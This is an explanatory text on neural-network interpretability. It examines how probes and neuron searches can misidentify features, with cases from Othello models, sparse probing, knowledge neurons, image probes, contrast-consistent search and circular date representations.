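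Nanda's new labels were "mine" for discs of the player about to move, "yours" for the opponent's discs, and "empty". As a quick test, Nanda trained one linear probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Both were almost perfectly accurate. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns with its black and white answers swapped, and the two probes' directions were nearly opposite.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then used the new labels to train linear probes on all turns together and tested the probes on 1,000 new games. The table gives the percentage of squares each method classified correctly at three of the network's layers.

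| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 35.1 | 34.8 | 34.5 |
| Most likely colour for each square and move number, without a probe | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Linear probe: black, white, empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear probe: black, white, empty | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Linear probe: mine, yours, empty | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 |

The baseline for the untrained network looks too low, because answering "empty" for every square would be right about 47% of the time, and Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71% to 73% on an untrained network. The main comparison is between two linear probes on the trained network that differ only in their labels, so it doesn't depend on this baseline.

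### Why changing turns hides the colours

The colour of a disc depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. Let $o$ be $+1$ for a "mine" disc and $-1$ for a "yours" disc. If $k$ is $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, then

$$k = s \cdot o$$

This is the exclusive-or from the review example, written with $+1$ and $-1$ instead of 1 and 0. Over a whole game, black discs and white discs are equally likely to belong to the player about to move, so a linear probe cannot use $o$ to predict colour, even if the network represents $s$ and $o$ along separate directions. Yet $o$ is what distinguishes the discs on any given turn. Nanda's quick test worked because restricting the data to one player's turns makes $s$ constant, and colour and ownership then become the same label up to a swap.

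A nonlinear probe can recover the colour with just two hidden units per square, because

$$k = |s + o| - 1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+o) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-o) - 1$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $s$ and $o$ are equal, the right-hand side is $2 - 1 = 1$, which means black. If they differ, it is $0 - 1 = -1$, which means white. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probe had learned a combination of this kind. The network can easily supply $s$, since Black moves first and the players alternate except when one of them has to pass.

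### Why 75% accuracy meant almost nothing

A linear probe can get nearly 75% of squares right without any information about the colour of the discs, so a score of 75% is weak evidence that it has found a good part of the board.

Empty squares are easy to recognise, because a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after only the first layer's attention heads, the components that copy information between positions in the sequence. According to Li and colleagues, a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time, so 47.05% of squares are empty on average. A probe that recognises all of these and tosses a coin for the colour of every disc would have an expected accuracy of

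$$0.4705 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5295 \approx 0.735$$

or 73.5%. At 75%, a probe that recognises every empty square gets the colour right for only about 53% of the discs. Even this small advantage over a coin toss may not come from information about individual discs. The player who has just moved has gained discs at the opponent's expense, so guessing that player's colour everywhere should be right slightly more than half the time.

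Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined the result using a stronger baseline of classifiers trained without the network's activations. Their inputs for each square included whether anyone had played there, which player had, and how many moves ago, but they did not compute which discs had flipped. The best of them classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. Garg's linear colour probe on the network's activations reached only 74%, and adding the activations to a linear classifier that already had the disc placement information did not improve its accuracy.

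With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the same kind of baseline scored 81% and a linear probe scored 99%. The probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Since the baseline left out only the flips, this is good evidence that the network's activations linearly encode the effect of the flips.

Garg's nonlinear colour probe reached 89%, well below the 98% in the earlier studies, but Garg trained it on far fewer positions, about 4,700 per square. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" did much better with the same number of positions. A flexible probe can make up for badly chosen labels, but in this experiment it would have needed more data.

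### Both kinds of intervention worked

To test whether the network uses the board to choose its moves, Li and colleagues changed the activations while the network ran. They chose one disc to flip in an unfinished game, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as its new colour. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers could otherwise use information about the original board.

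For an altered board with $N$ legal moves, the researchers compared those moves with the network's top $N$ predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Without an intervention, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors because they still fitted the original board. With the intervention, the average fell to 0.12. The intervention also worked on boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

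Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a much simpler change. To turn an opponent's disc into one belonging to the player about to move, they added a constant multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activation at every layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method.

The original intervention succeeded even though "black, white or empty" was not the simplest description of what it changed. This is probably because the player to move is fixed in any one position, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. Gradient descent on a colour probe could therefore move the activation along the ownership direction without anyone knowing the direction existed.

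The difference between 0.12 and 0.10 is too small to favour one description over the other. A better argument for the new labels is that one fixed direction per square works on both players' turns. To make a disc black, a researcher using colour labels would have to add that direction on Black's turns and subtract it on White's.

Both methods worked best when they changed several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) suggests that this is because the network builds its representation of the board gradually and uses it in several layers. Controlling that representation can take changes in more than one layer, even though probing a single layer may be enough to read it.

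### An error about form

Li and colleagues were right that the network keeps track of the board and uses it to choose moves. They recovered the board with a nonlinear probe, and Nanda later recovered it with a linear one. Their mistake was about how the network represents the board, so this is not an example of a search finding a feature the network doesn't have.

The mistake could easily have been more serious. Someone who had tried only linear probes with colour labels would have found little beyond what can be inferred from where discs were placed, and might have concluded that the network does not track the board at all.

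Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, as when we assume it labels pieces black or white because those labels seem natural to a person looking at a board. The network has to predict moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so labeling pieces relative to the player about to move lets it use the same computations for both. Nanda noted that another researcher, Haoxing Du, had made the same observation about networks that play Go.

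The case also shows that whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which property the researcher chose to label. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron equal to the square of their distance. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of the distance but a linear representation of the squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

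We can learn little from Othello about how often such mistakes occur in language models. The Othello network needs to know little besides the board, and researchers can compute the board's true state under any labelling. Researchers looking for deception or political opinion in a language model may have no short list of alternative labels to try, and no rules that give the right answer for each example.

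### What the better labels led to, and what they left unexplained

The new labels made other parts of the network easier to understand. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. If moves were labeled black and white, these heads would appear to switch colors every turn.

The researchers also tested another proposed feature, whether the latest move had flipped the disc on a given square. A linear probe for "flipped" reached an F1 score of about 97%. F1 combines the share of flipped discs that the probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, which makes it more informative than accuracy when flipped discs are rare. To test whether the network uses this feature, they picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations.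 They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on a board where the disc had kept its old colour. Subtracting the direction reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This shows that the feature affects the choice of moves, though the subtraction removed a smaller share of the errors than the edits to the board did.

The finding was unexpected. A person would update the board after each move by flipping the trapped discs, but a game can have up to 60 moves, and a network with eight layers can't make that many updates one after another. Nanda and colleagues thought the feature was a clue to how the network computes the board, but they hadn't worked out the full method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later used probes for the board and for flipped discs to check its explanations of individual neurons.

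The board did not explain everything the network does. If the network first computed the board and then the legal moves, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer where their probes got all 64 squares right, and the first layer where the network's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and did so more often as the game went on. This also happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal.

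One possible explanation is that the network has a shortcut for the late game. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simple rule about which squares are empty and what surrounds them may often be enough. But changing the board still changed the predictions after move 30, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggested that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves and still uses the board alongside any shortcut.

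### Other networks and other rules

Later studies found the same kind of representation in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with the labels "yours", "mine" and "empty" work even on a single-layer Othello network.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven types of language model trained on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Because of concerns about the earlier probing methods, the study compared the models' internal representations with one another instead of training probes for "mine" and "yours". It concluded that its results are more direct evidence that language models can learn the board from lists of moves. This supports the part of the original claim that both descriptions share, but does not test which labels fit better.

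In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested the newer labels on networks they trained from scratch. Besides ordinary Othello, they used a version that flips only the outermost trapped discs, one that removes trapped discs from the board, and one with ordinary rules but scrambled tokens. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the activations in all of them.

Some of the networks learned two games at once, so Chawla and colleagues could use probe directions from one game to edit the network's representation of the board in the other. In the network that learned both ordinary Othello and the version that removes discs, the two games' directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67. Even so, directions from the wrong game changed the predicted moves almost as effectively as directions from the right one. A direction can therefore work well in an intervention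 even if it doesn't closely match the one a probe finds for the same feature.

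## Can a neuron or direction predict the guessed feature and still represent something else?

The sports neuron mistaken for an athlete neuron was an invented example, but real language models contain similar neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, guessed more than 100 features, searched seven models for neurons that predict them, and then checked what else activates the best predictors. Several neurons represented something close to the guessed feature but not the same.

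### Searching for a few neurons at a time

The seven models, all from the Pythia family, have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The guessed features included the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, two-word phrases such as "social security", and people's occupations. Gurnee and colleagues turned each feature into a yes-or-no label and searched the MLP neurons of every layer for that feature.

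Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which are linear probes that may use at most $k$ neurons, and tried values of $k$ from 256 down to 1. With $k = 1$, the probe is one neuron and a threshold. With larger values, choosing the neurons is difficult because there are so many possible sets. A layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons and therefore about 134 million possible pairs. The researchers usually started with many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights and retrained the probe, repeating this until only $k$ remained. For small $k$, they also used an algorithm guaranteed to find the best set from a shortlist of promising neurons.

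Comparing values of $k$ gives only ambiguous evidence about a feature's form. If no single neuron predicts a label well but three together do, the network may store the feature in superposition, spread over three polysemantic neurons, or the label may combine several simpler features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a "living female soccer player". They found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. If the same layer also had a neuron for soccer, a three-neuron probe could pick out living female soccer players even though the network had no feature for that combination.

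### Athlete neurons that respond to whole sports

One set of labels covered players of American football, soccer, baseball, basketball and ice hockey. Each example was a passage ending in an athlete's name, and the probes used the activations on the surname. For each sport, the researchers looked for a neuron that separates its players from those of the other four, and they found such neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues then used a larger body of text to compute each neuron's average activation on every token in the model's vocabulary. Most of the "athlete" neurons responded to words about a sport in general, including its players' names, but the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

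The examples could not have revealed either mistake. Every passage ended in an athlete's name, so a neuron for baseball and a neuron for baseball players would have scored the same. Canada produces many professional hockey players but far fewer professionals in the other four sports, so a neuron for Canada can separate hockey players from the rest. It would presumably also fire on Canadian politicians and miss hockey players from Sweden.

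Even the neurons that fitted their labels best had exceptions. A neuron for French text also fired on French names in passages written in other languages. Many neurons for programming languages did not fire on comments, the notes that programmers write inside code. Gurnee and colleagues thought each of these neurons probably represented a single feature, but said that proving it would require defining "French" and searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

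### What a neuron's errors say about its feature

A single accuracy score hides the kind of mistake a neuron makes. Precision and recall separate false alarms from misses:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of positive examples on which the neuron fires, $FP$ is the number of negative examples on which it fires, and $FN$ is the number of positive examples on which it doesn't. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on positive examples, and recall is the share of positive examples on which it fires.

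Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons that don't match any category from a grammar book. One, in the largest model, had high recall and low precision for passive verbs. It fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that describe a noun, like "written" in "the letter written yesterday". The other, found in a search for verbs of any kind, had high precision and low recall. It fired on many verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other kinds.

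| Errors | What the model's feature may be | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|
| High recall, low precision | broader than the guess, such as sport instead of athletes | a polysemantic neuron that also responds to unrelated features |
| High precision, low recall | narrower than the guess, such as some verbs instead of all | a threshold that is too high |
| Many errors of both kinds | a correlated feature, such as Canada instead of hockey | a neuron that carries only part of the feature |
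| Few errors of either kind | the guessed feature | a correlated feature that the examples don't separate from it |

The explanations in the right-hand column are common enough to matter. Every neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision because it was polysemantic, not because it represented a broader feature.

Precision also depends on how rare the feature is in the test data. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. But in the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings. The score was high because the test used random tokens as negatives, and few of those come from headings.

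A neuron's precision depends on how common the guessed feature is in the test data. Suppose that a neuron fires on 98% of title tokens and 1% of all others. If half of the test tokens come from titles, its precision is 99%. If only one token in 200 comes from a title, as might happen in a collection of whole papers, its precision is 33%. Its recall is 98% in both cases.

### Neurons whose meaning seems to change with the text

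Searches for two-word phrases found the neurons with the best scores, but naming those neurons after the phrases was the most misleading. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on a phrase such as "social security" but not on either word when it is paired with a different one. For each of 21 phrases, they found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. In a much wider sample of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

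Three neurons each responded to many things besides "social security", but their summed activation separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination in the sample. "Social security" was therefore a reasonable name for the direction defined by the sum, but not for any of the individual neurons.

Researchers often check a neuron's name by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but this can mislead them. Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the "prime factors" neuron's strongest activations, and 16 of the top 20 were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would not have learned that the neuron also responds to English phrases.

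Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described the same danger two years earlier in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). For each neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, they found the sentences that activated it most strongly in several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme within one collection but a different theme in another. The same was true of directions that combine several neurons.

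The additive model of activations helps to explain how such a direction can seem to have one simple meaning. The value of an activation along a direction $w$, leaving out the noise, is

$$w \cdot h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

so every feature whose direction overlaps with $w$ affects the result. The strongest examples in a collection will tend to contain whichever high-overlap feature is common there. In an encyclopedia this might be song titles, and in a set of novels it might be arguments between characters. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection.

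Their result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than its wording suggests. The "neurons" in the study are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, which have no special status, so there was little reason to expect each one to have a single meaning. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that MLP neurons which promote one particular next token are less likely to mislead, because they should serve the same function in any context. For each neuron it studied, the examples that activated the neuron most came from at least two different kinds of text. It concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

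### Do some neurons store facts?

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made a more ambitious claim about single neurons. They proposed that each fact BERT knows, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, has a few MLP neurons that express it. They looked for these "knowledge neurons" by measuring their effect on the model's answers, instead of training a probe.

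For each of 27,738 facts, they gave BERT several sentences with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored a neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{a}$ and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the correct answer along the way:

$$\text{score} = \bar{a} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{a})\, d\alpha = P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$$

The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it shows that the score is how much the model's probability would drop if someone set this neuron to zero. For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored high on most of the differently worded sentences, to remove those that respond to a particular wording.

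They found 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For comparison, they made the same changes to the neurons with the highest activations, and neither moved the probability by more than 1.5%.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The procedure adjusted its threshold for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five, so the small number doesn't show that BERT stores facts in so few places. The 29% fall is also partly due to how the procedure chose the neurons, since it used a score that measures how much the probability falls without each one.

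Better evidence came from sentences that Dai and colleagues collected from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer hidden. It was close to zero on sentences that mentioned only the subject and on random sentences. The strongest examples for the Dublin fact contained the words "capital and largest city", whereas the weakest described Dublin as a place to visit. The neurons could represent the fact, but they could also respond when "capital" appears near "Ireland". Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations, so some of the neurons may represent the relation more than the individual fact.

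Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar, which few people would call factual knowledge. They looked for neurons that help BERT choose "this" or "that" for singular nouns and "these" or "those" for plural ones. The search found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for "this" or "that". By the measures Dai and colleagues used, these neurons were about as localised as the ones for facts, and they were in the same upper layers.

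Niu and colleagues then set the plural neuron to zero. Words such as "several", "both" and "various" became less likely, although they had not been used in the search, and most singular words became more likely. These changes support the name "plural neuron". But "scattered" also became less likely, even though English grammar allows it with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. A feature for the idea of several things, rather than the grammatical plural, might explain the result equally well.

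They also found that editing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. The largest effect on any of their grammar tests was a fall in correct choices from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which this kind of edit produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few neurons hold a fact by themselves. They are weaker evidence about what the neurons represent, because a neuron can represent the right feature and still be one of many that contribute to the answer. For example, a 29% fall lowers an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.64, which still leaves it the most likely answer.

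Niu and colleagues also tested more directly whether "knowledge" is the right word, using a different method that edits the weights of an MLP layer to change a fact. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still named Canada as the country whose capital is Ottawa. In another case, the edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that MLP layers store patterns of word use, which people can often interpret but which aren't facts in the usual sense.

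*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to a model that handles both images and text. It reports that the neurons it finds have a stronger effect on the target knowledge than those found by an earlier method. It also examines which parts of an image and which words the neurons correspond to. This is useful because a neuron's effect on the answer doesn't by itself justify the neuron's name.

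### Image probes that rely on the background

A direction can be misnamed in the same way as a neuron. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes trained only on false alarms did almost as well as ordinary probes. The directions of an ordinary probe and its false-alarm counterpart had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear together.

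To see more directly what the ordinary probes had learned, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also adjusted random images until their activations matched a probe's direction. For the "car" probe, this produced patterns that looked like roads and vegetation. When they removed the part of the direction shared with the false-alarm probe, those patterns became much fainter. The "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky in a corner suggests an outdoor scene.

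They also tested probes on pictures in which a random background replaced everything around the object. Average accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. The weights also showed that the probes relied on the surroundings, since only 16% of the evidence for a positive answer came from the area the object occupied.

Another kind of probe, trained to match the object's outline, lost much less accuracy when the background changed, falling from 63% to 59%. But it was a poor detector on normal pictures, so someone choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked the probe that relied more on the background.

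The ordinary probes still learned something about their objects. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how a small step along the "dog" direction changed the network's scores for pictures of dogs. The step raised the scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. A direction can therefore contain the guessed feature along with much else, as expected when a search returns a blend.

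The size of the problem may differ for other networks and concepts, since all the results come from one image network, ResNet50, and from concepts that are physical objects with a visible background. Each probe was trained on only 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. It had far more coordinates than pictures and could fit them perfectly, so the pictures did little to separate the object from its surroundings. Accuracy improved as the number of pictures of each kind increased to 250.

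In the test with new backgrounds, the network itself may represent the horse less clearly, because a horse pasted onto an unrelated scene is an unusual picture. Even the most robust type of probe reached only 61% on these pictures, so some of the fall to 55% may come from the network rather than the probe.

### Searching for truth without labels

Truth is harder to search for than horses or hockey players, because labels record what people believe, and other properties often correlate with those labels. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron using a set of true and false statements, but didn't find one. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising as the probes grew to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that even this probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected ending, which false statements tend to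 have.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a way to search for truth without labels. They wanted a method that would work even on questions people can't answer. Instead of labels, they used the logical fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations for both versions. Subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and doing the same for the "No" versions, removes the obvious difference between the two answer words. A linear probe then gives the probability that each version is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No".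 Training minimises the average of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \big[\min(p^+, p^-)\big]^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by outputting one half for every question, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities toward zero. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave higher accuracy on the test questions.

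CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five language models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were correct 67.2% of the time, after adjusting for any bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried misleading prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Probes trained on one task often worked on others, which suggested that CCS had found something more general than the answer to a particular kind of question.

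Burns and colleagues argued for calling this direction "truth" by assuming that few other features of a language model are likely to have the same logical consistency.

### Why CCS can find Alice's opinion instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if a question contains the letter "z" and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe gives $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The first term is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$. The second is also zero, because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is zero. This probe has the lowest possible error, even though its output doesn't depend on whether cats are mammals.

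The proof does not show that CCS will find such a probe in practice. The letter "z" is either in both versions of a question or in neither, so a direction for the letter alone would give both versions the same probability. The probe needs a direction that combines the letter with the answer word, with a high value for "Yes" if the letter is there and for "No" if it isn't. Marks found the same kind of combination, an exclusive-or, in Llama 2. CCS can go wrong in this way only if the network represents the combination along a direction.

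Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in real models. They tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on film reviews with the answers "positive" and "negative", then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones well before the words were added, but its accuracy on the reviews then fell to chance, and many of the probes identified "Banana" and "Shed" with 100% accuracy. The results varied between probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

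In a more realistic version, each prompt included a fictional character Alice's opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues chose the opinion at random, so it carried no information about the review. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

"Alice's opinion" may also be the wrong name for the direction. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction could represent whether the word Alice gives, "positive" or "negative", matches the answer at the end of the prompt. The prompt also included the statement that everyone copies Alice's answers, so the direction might represent which answer the model expects to come next. All three descriptions lead to the same predictions in this experiment.

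In another experiment, the prompts never stated Alice's opinion about the example in question. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, but they did well on other topics. Matching words can't easily explain this result, so it is better evidence that a search for truth can find a character's view.

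The test of logical consistency seems to contribute little to what CCS finds. Burns and colleagues also tried using the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. This method ignores consistency, yet its accuracy was 70.1%, almost as high as that of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on more answers than their accuracies alone would predict, and concluded that both find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference, the answer word, and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

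The distractions in these experiments were mostly artificial, and CCS often found the correct answers when nothing else stood out. But ordinary text often expresses people's opinions, and representing what those people believe can help a model predict the text. Those beliefs can satisfy the same logical conditions as the truth. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the work, one of the researchers suggested looking for differences in how a network represents truth and other consistent features, since consistency does not distinguish them.

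Logistic regression trained on the correct labels still worked well in all of these experiments, so the models still represented the information that CCS missed. People can supply those labels for film reviews, but not for the questions that Burns and colleagues had in mind. Even a complete set of correct labels would record what is true, which may differ from what the model represents as true.

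## What if the feature does not lie along a single direction?

Most searches look for one neuron or one direction whose value rises as the proposed feature becomes more present. Researchers who search this way are assuming something about the feature's form as well as its content, often without saying so. A network can represent exactly the property they have in mind and still need two or more directions to represent it. Days of the week, numbers and the truth of a statement are well-studied examples.

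### Seven days on a circle

Suppose that a network places the days of the week at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, with Monday as day 0. The position of day $k$ is then

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Tuesday (day 1) and Sunday (day 6) both have the value 0.62 on the horizontal axis, so they can't be distinguished along that direction alone. They differ on the vertical axis, where Tuesday is at 0.78 and Sunday at −0.78, so using both directions separates them. Tilting the horizontal axis by about 13 degrees gives every day a different value, but the days are out of order: Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

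A researcher who guessed that the network represents the days as the numbers 0 to 6 would still get an encouraging result, because the best linear prediction of the day's number from the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.81 with the true number.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best linear prediction | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

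Rounding the predictions gives the right answer for only three of the seven days. The largest errors are on Monday and Sunday, which are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering.

Yes-or-no labels can hide the circle. A straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest, so a linear probe can detect Monday, or the weekend, perfectly. It can't detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" from this plane, because other days lie between them. A probe using a real network's full layer probably could, but only because the layer has thousands of coordinates and there are just seven days to separate. Testing the probe on new sentences wouldn't reveal that this is why it succeeds, since they would mention the same seven days.

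### Finding the circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A pair of coordinates such as latitude and longitude might therefore be two separate features, if knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

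Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into learned directions, without first guessing that the days of the week form a circle. Two directions are enough to describe any point on a circle, but most points need both, and the autoencoder's training penalises it for using many directions at once, so it is likely to learn a family of similar directions, each pointing to a different part of the circle. The researchers grouped the learned directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and months did the same in Mistral 7B, another open language model.

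To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then trained a circular probe, a linear map from the activation to a point on a circle. They moved the point for the day in the prompt to the position of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so the circle's two coordinates were nearly enough to specify the day. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

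A circle doesn't show that a model can do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right.

### The model stores days on a circle but adds in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not move six steps around the circle of months, although the results above make that a natural guess and small networks trained only on modular addition do something similar.

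The main evidence comes from swapping small parts of activations between prompts. When the part that carries the sum was copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14. Across the month prompts, the model gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, which would not happen if the model only moved around a circle of twelve months, because 3 and 15 would be the same point on it.

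Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. At the last token of the prompt, where the addition happens, a circular probe could not reliably find the answer before about layer 22.

This is consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the activation on the word for the day or month. There, the model uses the circle to identify which day or month the question is about. But the shape of the representation did not reveal how the model then calculates the answer, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model Feucht and colleagues studied.

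It is also unclear whether the positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

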